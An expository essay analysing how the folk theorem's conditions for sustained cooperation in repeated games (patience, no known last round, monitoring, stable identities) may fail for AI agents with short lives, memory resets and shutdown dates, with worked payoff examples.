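# Why the folk theorem's conditions for cooperation may fail among AI agents

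## What folk theorems promise and what they assume

In game theory, a folk theorem gives conditions under which self-interested players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation that none of them would offer in a single meeting. These results are called folk theorems because game theorists believed them before anyone had formally proved them, as Ozdaglar (2010) recounts in *Repeated Games*. There are several folk theorems. Rasmusen (1992) attributes the variety to theorists' choices about what counts as an equilibrium, an outcome and "many" outcomes.

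The proofs rest on assumptions that fit two shops on the same street better than AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a model, typically a large language model, to act on someone's behalf. Its operator can copy it, wipe its memory, replace it, or shut it down after one task. How much this harms cooperation depends on what each assumption does in the proof.

### One game, played repeatedly

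Suppose two firms each run an agent, and the agents trade market data every week. Each agent can send data it has checked (cooperate) or cheap data it has not checked (defect). The payoffs, with the row agent's first, are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A single exchange, called the stage game, is a prisoner's dilemma here. An agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone. Each agent then gets 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

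In the repeated game, the agents play this stage game round after round and see what both of them did after each round. The history is the record of play so far, and a strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every possible history. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, calculates that with two actions per player, each player has 32 strategies in a two-round game and 2,097,152 in a three-round game.

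The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away gets weight δ², so receiving 2 in every round forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Multiplying such a sum by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round, on the same scale as the stage game's payoffs. Part of δ is ordinary impatience, which Ozdaglar links to an interest rate r through δ = 1/(1 + r). Part of it can be the chance that there is a next round. In the construction example, another contract comes up with probability δ after each one, so the expected number of contracts is 1/(1 − δ). The two parts multiply. If an agent values next week's payoff at 0.95 of this week's and has a 0.8 chance of still trading next week, its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

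### Grim trigger and the threshold of one half

Let both agents use grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, and defect ever after. An agent that keeps to this gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the plan is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The general formula divides the gain from one defection by the gap between the defector's payoff today and its payoff under punishment, and it gives the same threshold, (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.33 and defecting about 3.67, while at δ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 4.5. If δ is purely the chance of another round, the threshold corresponds to an expected two rounds, including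 the present one, which is a weak requirement. *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, derives the same threshold for the same payoffs.

A threat deters only if the player who makes it would carry it out when the time came. Game theorists capture this requirement with subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed those strategies. For grim trigger, there are only two kinds of history to check. If nobody has defected, the calculation above applies. If somebody has, the other agent will defect in every later round whatever happens, so defecting earns 1 in each round and cooperating earns 0. Carrying out the threat is therefore the best reply, which makes the threat credible.

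This check also covers more complicated departures, such as defecting in an elaborate pattern over many rounds. By the one-shot deviation principle, which LSE prove for discounted games, a pattern of departures can be profitable only if some single departure is. Suppose a pattern gained an amount g. Discounting makes the distant future worth so little that one can drop every departure beyond some date and keep at least half of g. That leaves a finite list of departures. Either the last one is profitable on its own, or deleting it leaves a shorter list that is still profitable. Repeating this step must eventually turn up a single profitable departure.

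Some textbook versions of grim trigger react only to the *opponent's* defections, and University of Helsinki's *Repeated games Lecture 10* (2005) points out that such a strategy is not subgame perfect. It requires an agent that has just defected to go back to cooperating, because its opponent has not defected, even though that opponent is about to punish it. Cooperating would earn the agent 0 in that round, while defecting would earn it 1. The fix is to defect after any past defection, including one's own. So even the simplest credible threat requires each player to remember its own past actions as well as its opponent's.

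In this game, 1/2 is also the lowest δ that allows any cooperation, at least among players who do not randomise. An agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment can push its average payoff lower. When δ is below 1/2, giving up 1 today by cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent averages more than 2 per round afterwards. Both agents cannot expect that, since their payoffs never add up to more than 4 per round, so they never cooperate in the same round. Their payoffs therefore never add up to more than 3. If one agent cooperated alone and then averaged more than 2, the other would average less than 1. The other would refuse this because it can secure 1 by defecting, so neither agent ever cooperates.

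### The theorems

Extending this example to other games requires two definitions. A payoff is feasible if the players can reach it on average by mixing the outcomes of the stage game, for instance by taking turns or by following a coin flip that all of them see. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it replies as well as it can. In the running example that payoff is 1, because the other agent's harshest action is to defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1. No equilibrium of the stage game or the repeated game can give a player less than its minmax payoff. The feasible payoffs that give both agents more than 1 fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

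Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, generalised the grim trigger idea. If a feasible payoff gives every player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, and players discount the future sufficiently little, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player gets exactly that average payoff. The players follow the agreed plan until someone departs from it, and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) restate the result in this form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They add that Friedman himself claimed only a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, though his strategies are also subgame perfect.

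Reverting to a stage-game equilibrium is a credible punishment, though sometimes a mild one. Harsher punishments could support more outcomes, but they may also hurt the punisher. Ozdaglar gives a game in which two players can earn 6 each, and the first can get 7 by deviating. The second player can hold the first to 0, but only by losing 100 in every round. A threat to do that forever supports the payoff of 6 each as a Nash equilibrium, even though the threat isn't credible.

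Fudenberg and Maskin showed that credible punishments still exist. In their two-player theorem, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players strictly more than their minmax payoffs is the average payoff of some subgame perfect equilibrium, provided δ is above a threshold below 1 that depends on the pair. If either player deviates, both minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. Deviating during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that going through it and returning to the plan still gives each player more than the minmax payoff.

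In the running example, this amounts to a forgiving version of grim trigger in which players return to cooperation after n rounds of mutual defection. A defector gains 1 today and loses 1 in each of the next n rounds, so deterrence requires δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1. One round of punishment is never enough for δ below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. As n grows, the minimum δ falls towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger itself.

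With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition. Two players can always hold each other to their lowest enforceable payoffs at the same time, but three may have no combination of actions that does this to all of them at once. Two must then punish the third, even if doing so lowers their own payoffs, so they need a reason to punish. Earlier proofs, for players who do not discount future payoffs, relied on longer and longer punishments for reluctant punishers. This fails with discounting, because extending a punishment far into the future hardly makes it any worse. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the punishers. After the punishment, players switch permanently to a plan that gives everyone except the original offender a small bonus, and a punisher who shirks becomes the next target.

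The full-dimension condition makes the bonus possible. It requires that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax have as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can rise without raising another's. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example that fails the condition, in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Their minmax payoff is 0, yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are. Whatever the three do, at least one of them can get 1/4 or more by switching actions, and nobody can punish that player without suffering the same loss.

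This condition is less of an obstacle to cooperation among many agents than it sounds, because it is needed only to reach payoffs down to the minmax. When universal cooperation gives everyone more than some stage-game equilibrium does, as in a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, Friedman's theorem applies without a dimension condition. In the running example, the two theorems cover the same payoffs because the stage-game equilibrium payoff and the minmax payoff are both 1.

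### What the proofs take for granted

Some of the folk theorems' assumptions are explicit, and others are implicit in the notation. For example, the proofs contain no written requirement for stable identities, but using the letter *i* for the same player in round 1 and in round 1,000 presupposes them.

| Assumption | Job in the proof | Running example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patience: δ is high enough | Makes the later loss outweigh the immediate gain | Below 1/2, defecting pays |
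| No known last round | Leaves a future in which to punish, at every point of the game | Both defect in the last round, therefore in the one before, and so on back to the start |
| Players observe and remember past actions | Lets strategies respond to a defection | A defection has no consequences |
| Stable identities | Makes the punishment fall on the player who defected | A defector returns under a new name and meets cooperation again |
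| Players depart one at a time | Holds everyone else's strategy fixed when testing a departure, and singles out whom to punish | The test does not cover two agents that change course together |
| Opponents are rational, and each player knows their payoffs and strategies | Makes the reply to a defection predictable | An agent that doubts the threat has no reason to heed it |

An equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have their players ignore any round in which several deviate at once. This is harmless for independent people, who would deviate together only by coincidence, but less clearly harmless for agents that run on the same model, which may deviate together because they reason alike.

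Repetition introduces the requirement in the table's last row. Standard theory assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that in the one-shot dilemma each player only has to know its own payoffs, because defection is better whatever the other player does. In the repeated game, cooperation is a best reply to grim trigger but a poor reply to an opponent that always defects, so a player must have the right expectation about the other's whole plan.

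### Possible, not guaranteed

That dependence on expectations shows how little a folk theorem predicts. It establishes that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium, but permanent defection is also one at every value of δ, since an agent facing an opponent that will defect regardless can do no better than defect. There are many other equilibria between these two, and in some of them one agent exploits the other. In the running example, suppose a public coin decides each week whether both agents cooperate (55 per cent of the time) or the first cooperates while the second defects (45 per cent). The first agent averages 1.1 and the second 2.45. If grim trigger enforces this arrangement, it is a subgame perfect equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.91, because the exploited agent still prefers an average of 1.1 to the 1 it would get from permanent defection.

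Repetition can even leave players worse off than a single round would. Ozdaglar constructs a three-action game in which one action is best whatever the other player does, so a single round pays each player 2. When the game is repeated with δ of at least 1/2, it also has an equilibrium that pays each player only 1 in every round, because the players punish anyone who tries to do better. Having more than one equilibrium becomes a practical problem when different developers train agents that have never met.

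The theorems' assumptions are sufficient for cooperation, so showing that AI agents violate one of them does not show that cooperation is impossible. The effect of each violation has to be worked out case by case. For example, players don't always need to observe each other's actions perfectly. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. Their central condition is, roughly, that the signal can tell one player's cheating from another's. Cooperation can also survive a known last round. LSE describe a game played exactly twice in which the players cooperate for 5 each in the first round, although either could get 6 by deviating. They cooperate because the stage game has two equilibria, one giving each player 4 and the other giving each player 1, so they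 can play the good one at the end as a reward or the bad one as a punishment. A δ of 1/3 is enough. This does not work in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, because the stage game has only one equilibrium.

### Who the player is

Most of those cases depend on who the player is, a question that doesn't come up in textbook examples. A shopkeeper chooses the actions, collects the payoffs, is still there next week and has a face that customers recognise, so "player *i*" is clearly the shopkeeper. With AI, these roles are divided among several entities, each of which could be considered the player. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and memory. It picks the actions and may last only ten minutes. An agent, such as "the data-trading agent of firm A", is a role that thousands of instances may fill in turn or at the same time. The principal is the person or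 firm on whose behalf the agent acts and who bears its gains and losses. The provider is the company whose model drives the agents of many principals, so it shapes how all those agents behave. The folk theorem's conditions can hold for one of these candidates and fail for another. If firm A sets its agent's instructions, keeps the records and cares about next year's trade, the firm can be a patient player however briefly each instance runs. If an instance pursues only the score on its present task, and nothing that happens afterwards affects that score, its δ is 0.

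## Short lives and known endings

An instance with a δ of 0 is the extreme case of a wider problem. The chance of a next round itself has two parts, so δ is the product of three numbers:

δ = v × s × c

The valuation v is the weight the agent gives to a payoff it is sure to receive next round. The survival probability s is the chance that the agent is still the same player next round. The continuation probability c is the chance that the two sides meet again, given that the agent survives.

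A fully patient agent has v = 1. If it survives each round with probability 0.9 and the relationship continues with probability c = 0.5, its δ is 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the running example's threshold of 1/2. Cooperating is then worth about 3.64 and defecting about 3.82, so the agent defects. More patience cannot help, because v is already at its maximum. Certain survival would raise δ to exactly 1/2. If the survival probability stayed at 0.9, c would have to rise to about 0.56 for δ to reach the threshold.

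Multiplying the numbers is correct only because c is conditional on survival. An operator may shut an instance down because the trading relationship has ended. Multiplying separate estimates of the agent's survival and the relationship's survival would then count the same event twice. If all the shutdowns in the example happened that way, δ would be 0.5.

The three numbers are also measured per round, not per hour. An instance with an even chance of surviving the next hour has an s of 0.5 if it trades hourly, but about 0.99 if it trades every minute. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses the same arithmetic for games of fixed length. When players move K times a year instead of once, the discount factor per move is the K-th root of the annual one, so it approaches 1 as K grows. A ten-minute life is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but it becomes one when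 an agent deals with each partner only once or twice before it disappears.

### What sets the three numbers for AI agents

The answer depends on whether the player is the instance or the principal.

| | If the instance is the player | If the principal is the player |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuation** | Training horizon and discounting, instructions | Interest rates, business plans |
| **Survival** | End of the task, context resets, retirement of the model | Whether the firm stays in business |
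| **Continuation** | Number of dealings with one partner within the task | Whether the two firms keep trading |

Training affects v, the weight an agent gives to later payoffs. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward as the model attempted tasks. The developer decides how long each attempt, or episode, lasts and how heavily to discount rewards that come late in it. Payoffs that arrive after the episode ends don't affect what the model learns. Training therefore favours defection if every episode contains a single exchange, even if defecting harms the principal a week later, but it can favour reciprocity if an episode contains hundreds of exchanges with the same partner. A short training horizon doesn't prove that the deployed agent has a v of 0, because language models also follow instructions. An instruction to protect the firm's standing with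 its suppliers may raise v well above what the episodes alone would produce.

A context reset wipes an instance's working memory. If the next instance reads its predecessor's notes and continues the same plan, the reset hardly matters, and s for the agent as a role stays close to 1. Retiring the model disrupts continuity more, because its successor may inherit the notes and still behave differently, for instance by forgiving a defection that the old model would have punished. The same player survives only if both the record and the strategy carry over.

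Cooperation is also harder to sustain when the partner can lose its memory. Suppose the partner keeps its record from one round to the next with probability m and otherwise starts over by cooperating. The condition for grim trigger then becomes δ × m ≥ 1/2, because punishment lasts only as long as the partner remembers the defection.

### Can a lasting principal supply the patience?

Perhaps the relevant player is the firm rather than the instance. If firm A keeps the accounts and instructs each new instance, as a shop owner does with cashiers, the discount factor δ that matters is the firm's.

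This reply is strong partly because it requires so little of the instance. Suppose each instance counts the present payoff in full and gives weight w to everything its principal will earn in later rounds. Defection gains 1 now and costs the principal 1 in every later round, a loss worth δ/(1 − δ) at the principal's δ. The instance cooperates if w × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. If the principal is patient, with a δ of 0.95, a w of about 0.05 is enough, provided that later instances have the same w. If δ is 0.6, w has to be at least about 0.67.

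At w = 0, however, the principal's patience has no effect, and the instance defects on behalf of a firm that would much prefer it to cooperate. The firm has good reason to correct this through training or instructions, but it may notice the problem only after a supplier has stopped sending good data.

The reply also fails when the principal stays in the market no longer than the instance does. Someone who uses an agent to sell one car, for example, has no future dealings in the car market to protect. It also fails when partners cannot tell that today's instance and tomorrow's act for the same firm, because they then cannot punish the firm for what an earlier instance did.

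Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, model successive generations of finitely lived players who care about their successors in a way that gives them the same preferences as an infinitely lived player. An AI instance that counted its successors' payoffs as its own would fit that description. Players who don't care about their successors at all can also sustain cooperation, but only if their lives overlap.

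### Patience on one side only

Often only one side has a lasting principal. A marketplace that has traded for years may deal with thousands of agent instances that each make one purchase and stop. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses this kind of relationship. In its model, short-run players act once and care only about that round, while long-run players remain permanently. All players see all past play before they act.

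A short-run player plays its best reply to what it expects in the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that reply is to defect, whatever the long-run player has promised. The long-run player therefore has nothing to gain by cooperating. In the running example, both sides get 1 in every round, even if the long-run player's δ is 0.999.

Cooperation can survive if the short-run agent moves first and the long-run agent replies after seeing its move. The short-run agent then cooperates out of self-interest, because it gets 2 if it cooperates and the other reciprocates, but 1 if it defects and the other retaliates at once. The long-run agent could exploit it and take 3, but would then face defection from every later arrival, so it reciprocates as long as its own δ is at least 1/2. If the short-run agent moves second, it defects and cooperation collapses. So when a short-lived buyer trades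 with a long-lived seller, the buyer should pay before the seller delivers.

Some games allow one-sided patience to work even when the players move simultaneously. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of how language-model agents cooperate, include this trust game:

| | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First player invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
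| **First player declines** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping is better for the second player whatever the first one does. A first player who expects this declines, and both get 4. But unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, the first player isn't tempted to exploit a trustworthy partner. If the second player is going to share, the first earns 10 by investing and 6 by declining, so only the second player needs a reason to resist temptation.

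Suppose a long-lived second player faces a new first player each round, and each first player invests as long as the second player has always shared. The second player gets 10 per round if it always shares. If it keeps once, it gets 20 that round and 4 in every later round, because nobody invests again. Sharing is at least as good if δ ≥ (20 − 10)/(20 − 4) = 10/16, or 0.625. This holds even if the first players' δ is 0. If the roles are reversed, the short-lived second players always keep, so the long-lived first player never invests, however patient it is.

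Fudenberg and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games that mix long-run and short-run players. It covers the payoffs that long-run players can reach while every short-run player makes a best reply, and it needs the usual dimension condition only for the long-run players. Short-run players must also be making best replies when they punish. In one example, a short-run player has an action that would hold the long-run player to −2, but another action always gives the short-run player a higher payoff. The short-run player will never choose the harsher action, so the worst credible punishment leaves the long-run player with 0. This means short-lived agents cannot serve as punishers if punishing lowers their own payoff.

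Short-run partners can also impose a loss that patience never removes. In another example, the short-run player takes the action the long-run player wants only if it cannot predict the long-run player's choice. Suppose the long-run player tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that then earns it 4 and one that earns it 2, for an average of 3. If others see only the chosen action, the long-run player can take the 4 every time and claim the coin chose it. To prevent this, the plan must follow each 4 with a penalty that cancels the advantage, even when the coin did choose the 4. The long-run player's average can then never exceed 2, at any δ below 1.

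If it is patient enough, it can get a payoff of 3 when others can inspect the coin afterwards. A program could allow that by committing to a random seed in advance and revealing it after the round.

### Overlapping generations

Finite lives do less damage to cooperation when they don't all end together. In the running example, suppose each agent lives for ten rounds and the two firms replace their agents at different times, so that every agent spends five rounds with an older partner and then five with a younger one. Both agents cooperate, except that an agent defects in its last round while its younger partner still cooperates. If any agent departs from this plan, all agents defect permanently, including those who arrive later.

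Over its ten-round life, an agent that follows the plan gets 2 in eight rounds, 0 in the round when it gives the gift and 3 in the round when it receives one. Its total is 19, against 10 under permanent defection. If agents value all ten rounds equally, none of them gains by departing from the plan. In its last round, an agent does best by defecting, which the plan already has it do. Defecting one round earlier would gain it 1, but it would then get 1 instead of 3 in its last round. A younger agent that withholds the gift gains 1 in that round but loses 6 over the rest of its life. The plan therefore holds even if agents don't care what happens after they retire.

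Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved the general result that players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods of overlap are long enough. He had in mind an organisation run by a sequence of long-lived but mortal members. The theorem needs no dimension condition because the survivors can wait until an offender has gone before rewarding those who punished it, so the reward cannot benefit the offender. Benoît and Krishna proved a similar theorem with a construction like the one above, in which each player gets outcomes it especially likes in its last rounds.

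Overlapping generations only partly solve this problem for AI agents. An agent that lives for one exchange has no later rounds to collect its reward for cooperating. A newcomer must also learn whether anyone broke the rules before it arrived, or it will cooperate with an agent it should punish. Lifetimes must also be staggered, but a provider that retires a model on a single date may remove both agents in a relationship at once. Finally, there can't be a known last generation, because the last young agent would have no successor to give it a retirement gift, and the agents would again be in a game with a known end.

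### Backward induction

Suppose both firms' agents have a budget for exactly ten exchanges, and both know it. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In the ninth, each agent knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperating brings no later benefit and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first, so each agent ends up with 10 instead of 20. This argument is called backward induction, and it works just as well for a thousand rounds.

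Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that defection in every round is also the only outcome of correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate by acting on recommendations from a device they all trust.

An AI instance's shutdown date causes cooperation to unravel only if the game also ends then for the player. This happens when the instance is itself the player, or when the firm directing it closes its own project on the same day. If the firm has years of trade ahead and the instance's partner knows this, the shutdown date causes no unravelling.

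An uncertain ending avoids the problem only if the number of rounds has no upper limit. Suppose a coin toss decides after each round whether play continues, but a token budget caps play at 1,000 rounds. The agents will defect in round 1,000 if they reach it, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 999, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues use a coin toss and don't announce an end, because players can rationally cooperate only if they don't know when repetition will stop.

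A falling continuation probability can have the same effect even without a last round. In an example of Benoît and Krishna's, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0 and lone cooperation −3, and the chance of another round starts near 1 and declines towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. The players can sustain any feasible payoff above the minmax if a lone defector gets 4, but only defection if it gets 5. This is because grim trigger needs a continuation probability of at least (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 in the first case, which the probability always exceeds, and (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6 in the second. Once the probability falls and stays below 0.6, cooperation is impossible in the second case, and players who foresee that date treat it like a last round.

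Agents that run on an ageing model could be in this position. If everyone expects the chance of replacement to rise until δ falls permanently below 1/2, cooperation in the running example fails today, even if today's δ is 0.95.

The result is less severe when players can choose *how much* to cooperate. Benoît and Krishna report a theorem by Bernheim and Dasgupta that some cooperation can survive even if the continuation probability falls to 0, as long as it falls slowly enough. As future play becomes less likely, the players can ask less of each other, which reduces the temptation to defect.

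### Which exceptions survive for agents that can count?

Backward induction needs a last round with only one possible outcome. When the stage game has several equilibria, players can reward or punish each other by choosing among them, as in the two-round game with payoffs of 4 and 1. Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985 that if every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, then with enough rounds and enough patience the finitely repeated game supports almost every payoff that the infinite one does. Their 1998 synthesis treats any repeated game as a finite stretch followed by an "end-game". Cooperation then depends on whether the end-game contains a large enough threat.

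A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so agents cannot deter defection in the last round by threatening to switch to a worse one. But real relationships rarely consist of a prisoner's dilemma alone. Suppose that two agents that trade data must settle on a common file format after their last exchange. Each gets 3 if both adopt the new format, 1 if both keep the old one, and nothing if their choices differ. Both formats are equilibria, so the agents can agree to adopt the new one if nobody has defected and the old one otherwise. Defecting in the last exchange then gains an agent 1 but loses it 2 afterwards. This deters defection if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, and the earlier exchanges are then safe too. The threat works even if the agents know exactly which exchange is the last. Where no such choice arises naturally, a deposit that the two sides divide after the last round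 can provide the threat.

Doubt about the other player can also stop the unravelling. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player, here firm B's agent, assigns a small probability q to firm A's agent being able to play only tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous action. Firm A's agent is in fact an ordinary self-interested player. If it departs from tit-for-tat, firm B's agent learns that it is not restricted to that strategy, and backward induction makes both agents defect from then on. Firm A's agent therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while it still has much to gain from future cooperation.

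Firm B's agent has its own reason to cooperate. Suppose it cooperates until the first defection. With n rounds left, it gains n over mutual defection if its partner is a tit-for-tat player, which has probability q, and otherwise loses at most 1. Its expected gain is therefore at least qn − 1, which is large when n is large.

With the running example's payoffs, the bound from Kreps and colleagues implies that firm A's agent plays tit-for-tat for certain while more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. That is 82 rounds if q is 0.1 and 802 if q is 0.01. The number doesn't depend on the length of the game, so if q is 0.01, the bound covers more than nine-tenths of a 10,000-round game. In a game of 20 rounds, it guarantees nothing unless q is above 0.44. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer than the bounds guarantee.

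The same pattern of cooperation follows even if firm B's agent knows that firm A's agent is not a tit-for-tat player, as long as A's agent isn't sure that B's agent knows this. The kind of doubt matters, though. If only one player is unsure about the other's payoffs in the stage game, both still defect throughout. If each thinks the other might prefer to return cooperation, there is an equilibrium with long cooperation, but also one without it.

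Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this theory experimentally and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. AI agents' ability to count rounds doesn't undermine the theory's case for cooperation, since the theory already assumes that agents know exactly how many rounds remain. Transparency could undermine it, because if extensive testing shows everyone that an AI model always defects near the end, q falls to 0. But testing could also show that a model reciprocates through the last round, which would give its partners good reason to cooperate with it.

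Another exception depends on the players' ability to count rounds. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that self-interested players can cooperate in a game of known length if the complexity of their strategies is limited. He measures complexity by the number of states in a finite automaton, a machine whose current state determines its action and whose next state depends on what the other player does. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

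To cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth, an automaton needs 100 states, one for each round. If it returned to an earlier state before the end, it would repeat itself and never defect. An automaton limited to 50 states therefore cannot carry out this profitable deviation. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, its first defection can come no later than round 50. Defecting gains it 1 once, then loses it 1 in each of the 50 or more rounds that follow, so it does better to cooperate throughout.

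Cooperation can survive even when the automata have enough states to count the rounds. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, also by Neyman, shows that this is possible in a long two-player game if the limit on one automaton's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The players can agree on a pattern of play so complex that following it uses up the states they would need for counting.

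Neither version helps AI agents much in games of ordinary length. Seven bits of memory are enough to count to 100. A kilobyte of notes can be in 2^8,192 different states, far more than a number exponential in the length of a game of a few hundred rounds. Even an agent that counts poorly without notes can read the current round from a log or its remaining budget from its instructions.

Some agents may know which round is the last and still not bother to defect in it. Defecting only in the last of 100 rounds raises an agent's payoff for that round from 2 to 3, which raises its total from 200 to 201. Benoît and Krishna, building on work by Radner, prove folk theorems for players who ignore gains this small relative to the whole game. They also raise the objection that the gain is not small relative to what is left of the game.

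Whether such slack persists depends on how hard developers optimise their agents. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Defectors eventually exploited cooperators and wiped out cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Repeatedly selecting AI agents for their scores in games of fixed length would also push them towards defection, perhaps slowly.

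The exception that best fits agents with budgets and shutdown dates is a game whose end date is not common knowledge. Backward induction requires that both players know the date, that both know that both know it, and so on without limit. Neyman showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that a tiny departure from this is enough to allow cooperation. In his construction, the players always know the number of rounds to within one and nearly always know it exactly.

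Suppose that each agent in the running example knows which round will be its own last, but sees only a constant probability h that the current round is its partner's last. Both cooperate until their own last round, defect in that one, and answer any earlier defection with permanent defection. An agent with two rounds left gives up 1 by cooperating now. If its partner is still there next round and that round isn't the partner's last, which has probability (1 − h)², the agent then gets 3 instead of 1. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 2(1 − h)² ≥ 1, which requires h to be at most about 0.29. The same condition is sufficient for an agent with more rounds left, so each agent defects only in its own last round.

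This works only while the dates stay private and no common limit applies. Agents share a last round if a platform closes all their accounts at the same time, or if an operator announces its agent's shutdown date to every partner without naming a successor.

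## Seeing, attributing and remembering past actions

Every threat described so far depends on someone noticing a defection. In the running example, firm B's agent can punish firm A's agent for sending unchecked data only if it can tell that the data was unchecked, knows who sent it, and still has this information at the next exchange. In game theory, monitoring means what players learn about each other's past actions. Monitoring is perfect if everyone sees every action. It is imperfect but public if everyone sees the same noisy signal, such as a market price or a score on a platform. It is private if each player gets its own signal, which the others don't see.

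AI agents seldom have perfect monitoring of one another. Suppose firm A's agent sends data to firm B's agent. The logs of its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) show whether it checked the data, but firm A keeps those logs private. Firm B's agent sees only the data it receives, and since even careful checks miss some bad data, it can't conclude from bad data alone that firm A's agent skipped the checks.

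### What false alarms cost

Suppose both agents see the same report on quality after each exchange. The report is bad with probability ε if both cooperated, and with a higher probability q if one of them defected. Both agents play a noisy version of grim trigger, cooperating until the first bad report and defecting from then on.

Let X be the value of still being in the cooperative phase, over and above the value of permanent defection. Mutual cooperation pays 1 more than mutual defection this round, and the phase survives into the next round with probability 1 − ε, so

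X = 1 + δ(1 − ε)X, which gives X = 1/(1 − δ(1 − ε)).

Defecting gains an agent 1 now and raises its chance of losing X from ε to q. Deterrence therefore requires δ(q − ε)X ≥ 1, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.77. With no false alarms and certain detection (ε = 0 and q = 1), it is 1/2, as before. If q is at most 2ε, this strategy never works, however patient the agents are. False alarms alone end cooperation after 1/ε rounds on average, so X is always less than 1/ε. When q is at most 2ε, defecting raises the chance of losing X by at most ε, so the defector's expected loss is less than the 1 it gains.

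False alarms also lower payoffs when nobody cheats. The average payoff under this strategy is 1 + (1 − δ)X, which is 1.53 instead of 2 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. More patience lowers the average further, to 1.09 at δ = 0.99, because patient agents give more weight to the distant future, when a false alarm will almost certainly have ended cooperation.

Temporary punishments waste less than permanent ones. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. A low enough price sets off a price war, after which the firms go back to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the price war. They fight it anyway, because if they excused low prices, each would start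 to overproduce.

In the running example with δ = 0.9, five rounds of mutual defection after each bad report are enough to deter cheating, and they raise the average payoff from 1.53 to 1.73. Such improvements are limited because a bad report must reduce an agent's future payoffs by at least 1/(q − ε) to cancel the gain of 1 from defecting. Cooperating agents get a bad report with probability ε, so they lose at least ε/(q − ε) per round on average. If every punishment lowers both agents' payoffs equally, neither can average more than 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75 at any δ.

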